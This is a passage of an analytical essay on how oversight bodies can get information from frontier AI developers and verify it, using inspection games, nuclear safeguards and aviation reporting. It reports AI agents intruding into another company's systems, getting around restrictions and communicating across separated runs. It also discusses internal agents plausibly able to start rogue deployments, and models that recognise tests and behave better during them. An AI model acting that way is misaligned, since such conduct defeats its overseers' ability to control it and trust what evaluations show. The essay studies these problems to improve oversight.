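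The basic game also assumes that disturbances do not adapt to the regulator. A developer, however, can study its overseer and arrange its work so that the overseer's responses do not fit. Ashby recognised that contests between opponents belong to game theory, which he mentions only briefly. Against such an opponent, an oversight body may need more variety in its responses than technical failures alone would require. It may also benefit from being unpredictable, although in the entropy formula randomness in the responses only makes control worse.

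Rosenbacke and colleagues review cybernetics, reliability research and other theories to support their proposals, but they acknowledge that none of this establishes that the proposals will work. The theories help explain why a measure has a certain form and how it might fail, but they do not provide success rates. The histories above are too few and too different from each other to provide them either.

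An institution's capacity to regulate is uncertain. Ashby suggested that Hitler's control over Germany, often described as total, amounted to "just 1 man-power", but added that the future would have to test whether this was true. A ruler who acts through thousands of officials has their capacity as well as his own, to the extent that they tell him the truth and do what he wants. The law of requisite variety therefore does not imply that the committee of ten Trump said he was considering would be too small to oversee AI, because its capacity would depend on how many inspectors, engineers and outside researchers reported to it honestly.

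## How an overseer gets the information it needs

People who report to an overseer may have reasons to leave something out. Economists study this as the principal–agent problem, in which a principal relies on an agent who knows more about the work and has different goals. A car owner who asks a mechanic whether her brakes need replacing cannot see the state of the brakes or how carefully he checked them. AI oversight involves a chain of such relationships, in which a legislature relies on an oversight body, which relies on a developer's managers, who rely on their engineers.

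The overseer has to find out what the developer is doing, because the textbook remedy of paying the developer for good results works badly here. The most important result is the absence of a disaster, which looks the same whether the developer was careful or lucky.

### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In the paper's model, a principal and an agent face several projects that look alike at first. Each can spend effort to learn the projects' payoffs, and the principal succeeds with probability *E* and the agent with probability *e*. If the principal is informed, she picks her favourite project. If only the agent is informed, he recommends his own favourite and she approves it, because choosing blindly could turn out much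 worse. The agent's choice therefore prevails with probability (1 − *E*)*e*.

Suppose an oversight body has a 20% chance of understanding a decision and the developer has a 90% chance. The developer's choice then prevails in 72% of cases (0.8 × 0.9), although the overseer holds all the formal authority. The overseer's choice prevails in 20% of cases, and in the remaining 8% neither side knows enough to act. Raising the overseer's chance of understanding the decision to 50% cuts the developer's share to 45%.

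How much this matters depends on how far the two sides agree. If the principal gains *B* from her own favourite and on average α*B* from the agent's, her expected gain, before accounting for her effort, is *EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*. With the same probabilities, she gets 85% of *B* when α = 0.9 but 27% when α = 0.1. An overseer can therefore safely approve a developer's choice of office software without understanding it, but not its choice of when to release a model, where their interests may differ.

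In the model, close oversight also discourages the agent from learning about the options, because an agent who expects to be overruled has less reason to do so. As a result, *e* falls as *E* rises. But Aghion and Tirole limit this result to cases where nobody knows in advance which option is right. Where both sides already know what counts as misconduct, as with embezzlement, more checking improves behaviour. A body that oversees AI has tasks of both kinds. Checking whether a developer kept an AI agent off the internet need not discourage research, but second-guessing a new training method might.

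The principal approves blindly only because Aghion and Tirole assume that the agent's project never leaves her worse off than doing nothing. Releasing a frontier AI model might leave the public worse off. Aghion and Tirole point out in a footnote that a principal who fears a loss can withhold approval until the agent provides verifiable evidence that rules it out. Suppose a safe release is worth 10 to the public and a dangerous one is worth −90. An uninformed overseer should approve only if the probability of danger, *q*, is below 10%, because only then is 10(1 − *q*) greater than 90*q*. Above 10%, it can refuse and wait for evidence without understanding the AI model itself. This works only if the overseer can check the evidence, for example by repeating a test.

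The model's last result suggests that giving an oversight body stop power may reduce what developers tell it freely, unless it also has information rights, meaning enforceable claims to documents, people, premises or model access. Let β be the average share of his benefit that the agent keeps when the principal's favourite option is chosen. If the principal holds the authority, the agent gains from helping her to learn only if β > *e*. A developer with *e* = 0.9, for example, would have to expect to keep more than 90% of its benefit. If the agent holds the authority, he always gains from informing the principal, because she cannot use the information to overrule him.

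### Police patrols and fire alarms

An overseer can look for problems or wait for someone to complain. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, called these methods police patrols and fire alarms. With patrols, the US Congress examines a sample of an agency's activities on its own initiative. With alarms, it gives citizens, companies and interest groups ways to complain, and acts when they do. McCubbins and Schwartz thought legislators had good reason to prefer alarms, because other people then do most of the searching. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Learning from Oversight*, used formal models to work out when legislators can adapt to officials who know more than they do, and when delegating to such officials amounts to abdication.

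An alarm works only if someone notices a harm and knows where it came from. People usually know when an agency has wrongly refused their benefit claim, but nobody outside a laboratory knows that a model in training has learned to deceive its testers. Alarms can therefore cover released products and intrusions into other people's systems, but they miss most of what happens before release.

Alarms also carry little detail. *Delegation and the Regulation of Risk* argues that regulators make biased and inconsistent decisions when politicians monitor them through signals that are coarse compared with the complexity of what they regulate. For example, if politicians hear of a regulator only when a product it approved injures someone, the regulator has a reason to refuse too much, because holding back a harmless product for years sets off no alarm. If politicians hear only complaints from companies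 waiting for approval, the regulator has a reason to approve too much. The argument is theoretical and concerns the people who oversee regulators, but an AI overseer that depends on headlines would be under the same pressure.

Patrols have a different weakness. Because they cover only a sample, they are better at finding repeated practices than single events. If an overseer inspects a random 5% of training runs, it has a 5% chance of catching a fault that occurs in one run. If a bad practice affects 40 runs, the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%.

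### Periodic reports and document demands

The least demanding form of patrol is a report that the developer fills in at fixed intervals. It gives the overseer figures to compare over time and between companies. In *Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions* (2017), Thomas Eisenbach and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York describe large banks sending supervisors daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports.

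A company's regular report leaves out anything that the form doesn't cover or the company chooses not to enter. A 2013 Senate subcommittee report on the "London whale" trades found that JPMorgan had left a fast-growing portfolio of credit derivatives out of its regular reports to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency in early 2012. The portfolio lost at least $6.2 billion. The Office had about 65 examiners at the bank, but they did not follow up when other reports showed that the trading unit had broken its risk limits. More frequent reports would not have fixed the omission or the lack of follow-up.

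An overseer with a right to demand documents can decide what to ask about. Bank examiners have this right, and the EU AI Act gives the European Commission a version of it for general-purpose models. The overseer receives original records, such as test results or messages, instead of a summary written for it. But it has to know roughly what records exist, and the developer usually searches for them. The developer also has to be required to keep records, or it can delete its logs before anyone asks for them.

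An investigation at OpenAI shows how hard it is for an overseer to notice missing data. In July 2026 the company's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let researchers from two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that a planned two-day visit became six days over three visits. The researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. If they had been less expert, or had left after two days, they might have based their conclusions on the incomplete set.

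The assessors also had more material than they could read. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than human researchers'. An overseer with unlimited access and few staff would soon have the same problem. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, documents raise *E* only to the extent that someone understands them.

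### Resident inspectors

Some overseers keep staff at the sites they oversee. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began stationing inspectors at power plants in 1978 and extended the practice to every site after the Three Mile Island accident. It has long kept at least two inspectors at each site and reassigns them within seven years so that they don't grow too close to the plant's staff.

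Federal regulations give these inspectors "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees" once they have met the plant's security and radiation rules. The operator must give them a free office. Its employees may not warn each other that an inspector is coming unless the inspector asks them to. The inspectors can watch a control room at night, read the operators' logs and question any worker they meet. This gives the NRC the kind of local knowledge that Hayek thought no statistical report could convey.

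Inspectors who work on site can still miss the significance of what they see. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten through more than 15 centimetres of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a stainless steel lining less than a centimetre thick to hold back the coolant. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2004 that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors had known of acid deposits on the lid and of air filters clogged with them. The inspectors did not realise that these could indicate a serious problem, so they did not fully report what they had seen to colleagues who might have recognised it.

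The near miss at Davis-Besse shows that residents need specialists they can send an odd observation to before they know what it means. A single near miss does not discredit a programme that has covered the whole American industry for over four decades. No American commercial plant has had another core meltdown since 1979, but operators changed their training, equipment and procedures in the same period, so this does not prove the programme's worth.

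Most of the work at an AI developer takes place in software. An inspector stationed on site without access to the code, training logs and internal message channels would see less than a nuclear inspector does by walking through a plant.

### Access to the model

An overseer can also examine the model, most simply by having testers submit tasks and study the answers. With deeper access, testers can study the model's written reasoning, its internal activations (the numbers it computes while producing an answer) and its checkpoints (copies saved at different stages of training). This gives the overseer evidence about abilities and tendencies that the developer's staff may not have noticed.

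METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is among the most ambitious uses of such access so far. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR more direct access to non-public information than in earlier external evaluations. METR concluded that agents used inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, in which agents run without authorisation, but could not make them highly robust. Only a few months later, OpenAI's agents began to get around their restrictions. The assessment was therefore a useful general warning, but no one could have used it to predict which company would have an incident or when.

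Testing has two weaknesses that more computing power does not remove. A model that fails a dangerous task may succeed with better instructions or tools, so the failure does not set a firm upper limit on what it can do. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) mentions earlier joint work with OpenAI in which awareness of evaluation and oversight affected models' behaviour. An overseer also cannot learn from testing a model whether managers ignored a warning about it.

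### Incident reports

Aviation has the longest experience collecting reports of near misses. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood how low their approach clearance allowed them to fly. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly escaped. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

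The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a safety reporting programme in 1975. Because the FAA could also suspend pilots' licences, it was poorly placed to ask them to admit mistakes, so NASA took over collecting the reports. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System has operated since April 1976. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others describe what went wrong, analysts remove their names, and NASA publishes the reports in a database and sends out alerts about urgent hazards. The FAA generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days, but this protection does not cover crimes or accidents. The system has received more than two million reports, with about 100,000 a year in recent years.

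People choose whether to report, so the number of reports doesn't measure how common a hazard is. A rise may mean more danger or more trust in the reporting system. Data can also accumulate without anyone acting on them. In January 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Using data the Federal Aviation Administration already had, the National Transportation Safety Board then counted 15,214 earlier occasions in just over three years when airliners and helicopters there had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other.

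Warning signs at OpenAI were seen in May 2026, but nobody could interpret them until July. Rosenbacke and colleagues, drawing on a brief by a scientific panel set up by the UN General Assembly, report that the agents had also communicated between runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate.

A rule requiring developers to report serious incidents would probably not have helped in May, because nobody at OpenAI yet thought there had been one. An overseer who knew only what OpenAI's management knew would not have known either. To help, the rule would have had to cover unexplained anomalies, such as any traffic that crosses a barrier the developer believes to be closed. The overseer would then receive many reports of harmless events and need analysts to compare reports across companies, as NASA's analysts do across airlines.

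The threshold also affects how many incidents are counted. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026 and described the Hugging Face intrusion as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. That is an allegation, and the number depends on how the state defines loss of control. A developer with a narrower definition could honestly report far fewer.

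The mandatory reporting that Clayton has been considering could follow aviation's division of labour. Developers would have to report a short list of serious events to the body that can punish them, and engineers could report everything else to a separate office with no power to punish. Engineers who report would need broader protection than pilots have, because a pilot mainly fears the regulator, while an AI engineer also fears an employer who regards the information as a trade secret.

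### Whistleblowers

Whistleblowers can supply information that other channels usually miss, such as evidence that managers knew of a risk and hid it. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees revealed 17% of them, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the Securities and Exchange Commission. These shares cover only detected frauds and don't measure how many stayed hidden.

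Dyck and colleagues also found that in 82% of the cases with a named employee, the whistleblower claimed to have been fired, forced out or given substantially different duties. Money seems to encourage employees to expose fraud. In health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of what the government recovers, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. The industries differ in other ways too, so the reward may not explain the whole gap.

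An overseer still has to check an insider's account, because one person sees only part of a company and may be mistaken or angry. The greater danger is that nobody comes forward. OpenAI fired three employees in the autumn of 2026, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Balesni said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Even if OpenAI's account is correct, employees who are unsure which conversations are allowed will probably have fewer of them.

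### The embedded evaluators of 2026

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access like an employee's. In principle, the evaluator can read documents, work on site, use the models and talk to staff. Amodei and Altman pledged this in September.

Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture already had a business partnership with Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that evaluators are to observe training, speak with staff and examine how Anthropic builds and deploys its models. Standards for access and reporting had not yet been settled.

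The companies and the evaluators then argued over publication. Amodei had said that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control". Two people told Reuters that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publications. Anthropic said this did not describe all its talks. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their own conclusions, but that it would reserve the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information but did not seek approval over whole reports. The two sides cannot easily agree on what to redact, because the details a company considers secret may be the ones that reveal a risk.

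On 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company announced pilots with four organisations.

| Assessor | Subject | Main limits | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; OpenAI decides which staff they may speak to | Apollo Research, Mother Jones |
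| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | One run; narrower than METR's own proposal | thezvi |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no publication of results on internal-only models | Transluce, thezvi |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers | thezvi |

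In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes OpenAI's choice of assessors and the fact that it acted without being legally required to. METR sets its own priorities within the agreed run and can sample checkpoints and monitoring records. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes staff working on site to study how well internal tests capture deception and manipulation. OpenAI and Transluce also plan a longer assessment in early 2027, which would cover how test results influence release decisions.

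The pilots still fall well short of the pledge. METR proposed in October that evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would have. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx of the safety group Nightingale, who points out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replies that no standards for such evaluations exist yet, that it expects the relationships to deepen, and that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list.

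Apollo's terms require its assessors to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who approaches them but is not on the list. The assessors also cannot publish what an employee tells them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently. The second rule is defensible, since it keeps rumours out of the reports, and Apollo may disclose when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. The first is more damaging because whistleblowers lose the confidential access they would need most. An NRC inspector can listen to any mechanic with a worry, but an OpenAI engineer outside the list can reach Apollo's team only with the employer's knowledge.

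thezvi also observes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. They ask how models behave and whether tests and monitors work, so they may discover technical faults that OpenAI missed. They are much less likely to find a decision that OpenAI would prefer to hide. The most valuable concession may be Apollo's right to explain publicly what it could not examine, because readers can then judge how much weight a reassuring report deserves.

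### Wills's case for supervision

All these terms came from negotiations that a developer could have ended. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills argues for a legal duty instead. Supervision, as he defines it, gives public servants wide powers to gather information and discretion over how to act on it. Bank supervisors, for instance, review internal documents, interview employees at every level and assess new products before launch.

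Wills would begin with a law that forbids certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submits to supervision. Supervisors would start with regular reports and, if something concerned them, request further documents and observe internal meetings. At first they would mostly spread good practices from one developer to another. If they found serious risks, they could delay a release, require changes or revoke a licence.

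His main reason is the same uncertainty that founders cite when they leave a design open. Detailed rules written now could block harmless work, whereas supervisors can learn which risks are real before intervening. Supervisors can also see unannounced models that a developer uses internally, which neither the market nor product testing would reveal.

Wills acknowledges that supervision has several dangers. Companies that pay much higher salaries may win over the officials who supervise them. Discretion can lead to arbitrary decisions and leave companies unsure how to comply. Supervisors may be too zealous and impede useful innovation, or take on work that other regulators handle better. The information they hold would also attract hackers. His longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, therefore argues that governments should use supervision only where no other form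 of regulation can achieve the goal, where the goal matters more than the risks of official discretion, and where supervision could succeed.

In 2026, evaluators who depended on OpenAI's consent got incomplete transcripts at first and later a restricted list of people to talk to. This is good evidence for the legal right to information in his proposal, but it does not show that the same officials also need the broad discretion to punish that he would give them. A legislature could combine strong information rights with fixed rules about what follows from a finding. The officials would still need discretion over what to ask for, since nobody can list in advance every record that might matter.

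Wills expects discretion to encourage openness, because companies that cooperate can hope for lighter oversight. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the opposite happens when the two sides want very different things, because a well-informed superior is more likely to overrule the agent. Both can be right for different developers. A developer that expects supervisors to leave most of its plans alone risks little by being frank. But if its next release depends on a worrying test result, it could lose a great deal by disclosing that result, which is the information the supervisor needs most.

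## How an overseer checks what it is told

A developer may leave a worrying test result out of its reports or describe it too favourably. An overseer can compare the developer's account with records, staff and the model itself, but it can't check everything. Game theorists took up this problem in the 1960s, when the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating arms control. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) surveys the models that came out of that work and their later uses in other fields that involve inspection.

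### The inspection game

In the simplest version, a developer decides whether to follow a rule or break it, and an overseer decides whether to inspect. Neither knows the other's choice in advance. The developer gains *g* from an undetected breach and loses *F* if the overseer finds it. An inspection costs the overseer *c*. A breach does harm *L* unless the overseer inspects. The table gives the developer's payoff first and the overseer's second.

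| | Overseer inspects | Overseer does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Developer complies | 0, −*c* | 0, 0 |
| Developer breaches | −*F*, −*c* | *g*, −*L* |

If the overseer always inspects, the developer complies and the inspections waste money, but if it never inspects, the developer breaches and inspecting becomes worth the cost. Under any pair of fixed choices, one side would therefore gain by switching. In the only equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, the overseer chooses at random whether to inspect and the developer chooses at random whether to comply.

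Let the overseer inspect with probability *p*. A breach then earns the developer (1 − *p*)*g* − *pF* on average, and compliance earns zero. The developer is willing to choose at random only if these are equal, which gives

*p* = *g*/(*g* + *F*)

Let the developer breach with probability *q*. Inspecting costs the overseer *c*, and not inspecting costs it *qL* on average. These are equal when

*q* = *c*/*L*

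With *g* = 100, *F* = 400, *c* = 1 and *L* = 50, the overseer inspects 20% of the time and the developer breaches 2% of the time. The 20% inspection rate is enough because the penalty is four times the gain.

Inspections often miss breaches. If an inspection detects a breach only with probability *d*, the same reasoning gives *p* = *g*/[*d*(*g* + *F*)] and *q* = *c*/(*dL*). When *d* is one half, the overseer has to inspect 40% of the time and the developer breaches 4% of the time, both twice the rates under perfect detection. The developer breaches more because each inspection is worth less to the overseer, which therefore tolerates more breaches before inspecting.

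If inspections detected fewer than one breach in five, this developer would still gain on average from a breach, so even constant inspection would not deter it. With a detection rate of 10%, for example, the penalty would have to rise from 400 to at least 900 before inspections could deter a breach.

### Why a higher penalty may not reduce breaches

Suppose inspections work perfectly and a legislature raises the penalty, *F*, from 400 to 900. The inspection rate falls from 20% to 10%, but the developer still breaches 2% of the time, because *F* does not appear in the formula for the breach rate, *q*. If the developer breached less often, the overseer would save money by not inspecting, and breaching would become attractive again. The overseer spends less on inspections, but more breaches go undetected, and with these numbers the added losses exactly equal the savings.

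The political scientist George Tsebelis drew this conclusion about crime in the early 1990s, and it started a long dispute. *Penalty and crime with lumpy choices* (Franckx, 2002) sets out the assumptions behind the conclusion. Both sides move at the same time, so the overseer cannot announce an inspection rate and keep to it. Both face all-or-nothing choices, and the overseer gains nothing from a larger penalty.

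If any of these assumptions fails, penalties can matter again. In the model in *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013), the inspector keeps the fine, so a higher fine makes inspections more rewarding and breaches rarer. In the example above, the breach rate would fall from 1/50 to 1/450. But an overseer funded by fines would have a reason to look for breaches that are easy to prove instead of those that do the most harm.

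Franckx keeps the assumption that the overseer cannot commit itself, but lets the inspected party choose among several levels of compliance. Small changes in the fines still don't affect the probabilities of those choices, but large changes can alter which levels the party chooses between. A steep fine for skipping safety tests altogether might therefore move a developer from no testing to partial testing, even if it never made full testing more likely.

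Experiments have not settled the dispute. *Encouraging Compliance* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2014) found that fines deterred people from breaking the rules in a laboratory inspection game. But standard theory already predicted this for that version of the game, so the finding does not refute Tsebelis.

*Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) drops the assumption that people work out the equilibrium. In its simulations, citizens and inspectors copy peers who did better, and a strategy can die out by chance. High penalties then suppress crime, as do penalties that barely cancel the gain from it, while intermediate penalties work worst. When inspectors are very scarce, the size of the penalty stops mattering. If crime starts out rare, inspectors who find nothing copy those who don't inspect, inspection dies out and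 crime takes over. A handful of frontier developers is a poor match for a large population of imitators, but a small overseer could easily lose its inspection budget after a few years of finding nothing.

In the basic model, lowering the cost of an inspection does reduce breaches. If the cost falls from 1 to 0.5, the breach rate falls from 2% to 1%. Enforceable information rights can cut this cost, because inspectors don't have to spend weeks negotiating for each document.

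### Committing to an inspection rate

The overseer does much better if it can credibly announce its inspection rate. Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, calls this inspector leadership and extends an analysis that Michael Maschler published in 1966. The overseer commits to the same rate as before, 20% in the example. The developer now complies, because a breach would bring no gain on average and the overseer would not inspect less in response to good behaviour. The overseer's average cost falls from 1 to 0.2, since it inspects one time in five and suffers no undetected breaches. A higher penalty also becomes useful, because with *F* = 900 a rate of 10% is enough, which halves the cost to 0.1.

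The overseer has to keep inspecting even when it finds nothing, and each clean inspection will look like waste to whoever pays for it. Founders can protect this commitment by writing a minimum inspection rate into the mandate and funding it in advance. Developers need to be able to verify that the overseer chooses at random when to inspect. Maschler pictured an inspector spinning a roulette wheel in each period to decide whether to inspect.

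A fixed number of visits deters violations much less than a fixed chance of a visit each month. Suppose the overseer can make only one inspection in twelve months, the developer can see when it happens, and the penalty is again four times the gain. In von Stengel's solution, the overseer inspects in the first month with a probability of 1/16 and raises the probability each month until it visits. The developer complies until the visit and then knows it can safely break the rules. The chance that the visit comes before the last month is 11/16, so a developer that waits can expect to gain about 69 out of a possible 100. If the overseer instead had a 20% chance of inspecting every month, regardless of earlier visits, it would average 2.4 visits a year and the developer would have no month in which it could safely break the rules.

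### How many records to check

An inspector who arrives at a developer may find millions of records and has to choose which to read. If a share *r* of the records contains a fault and the inspector draws *n* at random, the probability of seeing at least one faulty record is

1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ

If 1% of records are faulty, a random sample of *n* records has a 0.99ⁿ chance of containing no faulty ones. For the inspector to have a 95% chance of finding at least one, 0.99ⁿ must be at most 0.05. So *n* must be at least ln 0.05 / ln 0.99, or about 298.1, which means checking 299 records. The number needed is roughly 3 divided by the fault rate. A rate of 10% takes 29 records and a rate of 0.1% takes 2,995.

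The sample size needed hardly depends on how many records the developer has, so even a small staff can check a very large company for common faults. But 299 clean records do not prove that the rest are clean. Among a million records, up to 10,000 could still be faulty at that level of confidence. And if only one record in the million contains evidence of a serious breach, a sample of 299 has a 0.03% chance of including it.

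The formula also assumes that inspectors notice every fault in the records they read. If they notice only half, a true rate of 1% looks like 0.5%, and the sample has to grow to 598 records. Records from the same training run may share the same faults, so 299 of them carry less information than 299 records from different runs.

Above all, the inspector has to draw the sample from a complete list. If the developer chooses the records or leaves some off the list, the calculation no longer holds. OpenAI's outside investigators, for example, could have learned little about the missing transcripts from a random sample of the incomplete set they were first given. An overseer therefore needs an independent way to estimate how many records should exist, such as a count of the jobs that ran on the developer's computers.

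### How nuclear safeguards became measurable

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes civilian nuclear technology and checks that countries do not use it to make weapons, began with a vague mandate and spent decades making it measurable. Its statute, in force since 1957, required it to set up safeguards so that material and equipment supplied through it would not "further any military purpose". The statute gave inspectors broad access to places, data and people, but didn't specify how much missing material would matter, how soon they should detect the loss, or how sure they should be.

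The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 obliged countries without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. The IAEA's 1972 model agreement for these countries defined the aim of safeguards more precisely, as "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material". "Timely" and "significant" still had to be defined, and an advisory group of experts proposed figures for them later in the 1970s.

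A significant quantity is roughly the amount of nuclear material at which the IAEA can no longer rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive, according to the definition quoted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*. It is 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 kilograms of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, which allows for unavoidable losses during manufacture. These figures are working thresholds, and a smaller amount can still be enough for a bomb. The one dropped on Nagasaki contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium.

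The experts based their goals for timely detection on how long a country would need to turn the material into weapon components. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* cites the principle that detection time should roughly match this conversion time, on the cautious assumption that the country has already prepared everything else. The usual goals became one month for unused plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for the same materials in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium. The one-month goal is looser than the principle, because the IAEA estimates that converting plutonium metal takes only seven to ten days.

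With these numbers, IAEA inspectors could calculate how much to inspect. Suppose a store holds 200 containers with 1 kilogram of uranium-235 each. To divert a significant quantity, the operator would have to empty 25 of them. By the sampling formula, an inspector who opens 23 containers at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one empty one. To detect a single empty container with the same confidence, the inspector would have to open 190.

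The IAEA could also assess its own work. Its evaluation for 2000 reported how far inspections had met the quantity and timeliness goals, with more emphasis in practice on quantity (Foundation for Defense of Democracies, 2017). But even metal and powder can be measured only so precisely. At a large reprocessing plant that separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, a 1% uncertainty is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities.

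Iraq then exposed a gap that better measurement could not have closed. Its safeguards agreement covered all its nuclear material, but in practice inspectors checked only what the government declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council gave the IAEA the right to search anywhere in the country, and inspectors found a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a site they had visited regularly. The IAEA's earlier findings about the declared material had been broadly correct.

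Safeguards may still have influenced what Iraq did, since the checks on declared fuel may be one reason why it built separate enrichment facilities. But they failed by the definition of Krieger, who applies inspection games to the IAEA's work and counts safeguards as effective if a country's best strategy is to comply. Late in 1990 Iraq started a crash programme to use its safeguarded fuel in a weapon, apparently hoping to finish before inspectors could stop it, but the war interrupted the work.

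The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, which aims to ensure that countries' declarations are complete. Countries that accept it declare much more than their nuclear material. The version published by the UK government (2018), for example, requires the location, status and yearly output of uranium mines that supply countries without nuclear weapons. Inspectors can use such information to check whether a country's declarations about its mines, factories, imports and reactors are consistent. They may also visit more places at short notice, usually 24 hours, and take samples that can reveal traces of undeclared work.

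Countries can decline the Protocol, so the ones that most need watching may be the hardest to check. The IAEA deals with uneven access partly by wording its conclusions carefully. India, Israel and Pakistan, for example, have agreements that cover only particular items. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that, for these countries, the IAEA concluded only that the items "to which safeguards had been applied" had remained in peaceful use. An AI auditor could do the same by listing, beside every reassuring statement, the models and records it examined.

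### What carries over to AI

The most useful practice an AI overseer can take from the IAEA is replacing vague terms with numbers. The overseer could define which events count, such as an agent entering an outside system without permission, then set a deadline for learning of them and a target probability of detection. The right deadline depends on how quickly harm can follow. OpenAI's agents replaced their deleted message board within days, so a three-month detection goal would have been far too slow.

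A developer could also train or use a model without telling its overseer, much as Iraq ran a secret nuclear programme. Training a frontier model takes many specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, so an overseer could compare the training runs a developer declares with the records of its data centres. A mismatch would show that something is missing from the declaration, as inspections under the Additional Protocol can. But records of chips and electricity would not show what the model can do or how it will behave.

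Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, considers verification the point where the comparison with nuclear oversight fails. Inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes without being as skilled as the people who built the plant. Nobody has an equivalent measurement for what an AI model can do. Evaluations can show that a model has a capability but cannot prove that it lacks one.

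A clean test result is therefore weak evidence, and how weak depends on how likely the test was to find the problem. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 20% chance that a model can carry out a dangerous task. If the tests would reveal an existing ability half the time, a clean result lowers that chance to about 11%. If they would reveal it only 10% of the time, a clean result lowers it to about 18%. A positive result can settle the question at once if the testers have documented it well.

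Tests of behaviour have a similar limit. If testers draw 299 tasks at random from ordinary use and the model misbehaves in none, they can be 95% confident that it misbehaves in fewer than 1% of such tasks. A model that handles a million such tasks a day could still misbehave in almost 10,000 of them. The result also doesn't cover new uses or an attacker who keeps searching for a request that makes the model misbehave.

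### When a model recognises the test

The arithmetic above holds only if a model behaves the same way in a test as in any other task. Rost, citing recent research, reports that frontier models can often detect when they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour, as Apollo Research also found in its work with OpenAI. How often this happens varies with the model and the test, so it is not safe to plan around a single figure.

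Testing is much harder even if a model recognises only some of its tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of ordinary tasks, but recognises nine tests out of ten and behaves perfectly in those. Testers will see a failure rate of 0.1%, and will need 2,995 tests instead of 299 to have a 95% chance of seeing one failure. If the model recognises every test, no number of tests will reveal the misbehaviour. Testers usually don't know how many of their tests the model recognises.

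In 2015 US regulators announced that Volkswagen had installed software in diesel cars that recognised laboratory emissions tests and ran the full emissions controls only during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by fitting instruments to cars and driving them on the road. Volkswagen's engineers did this deliberately, but an AI model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

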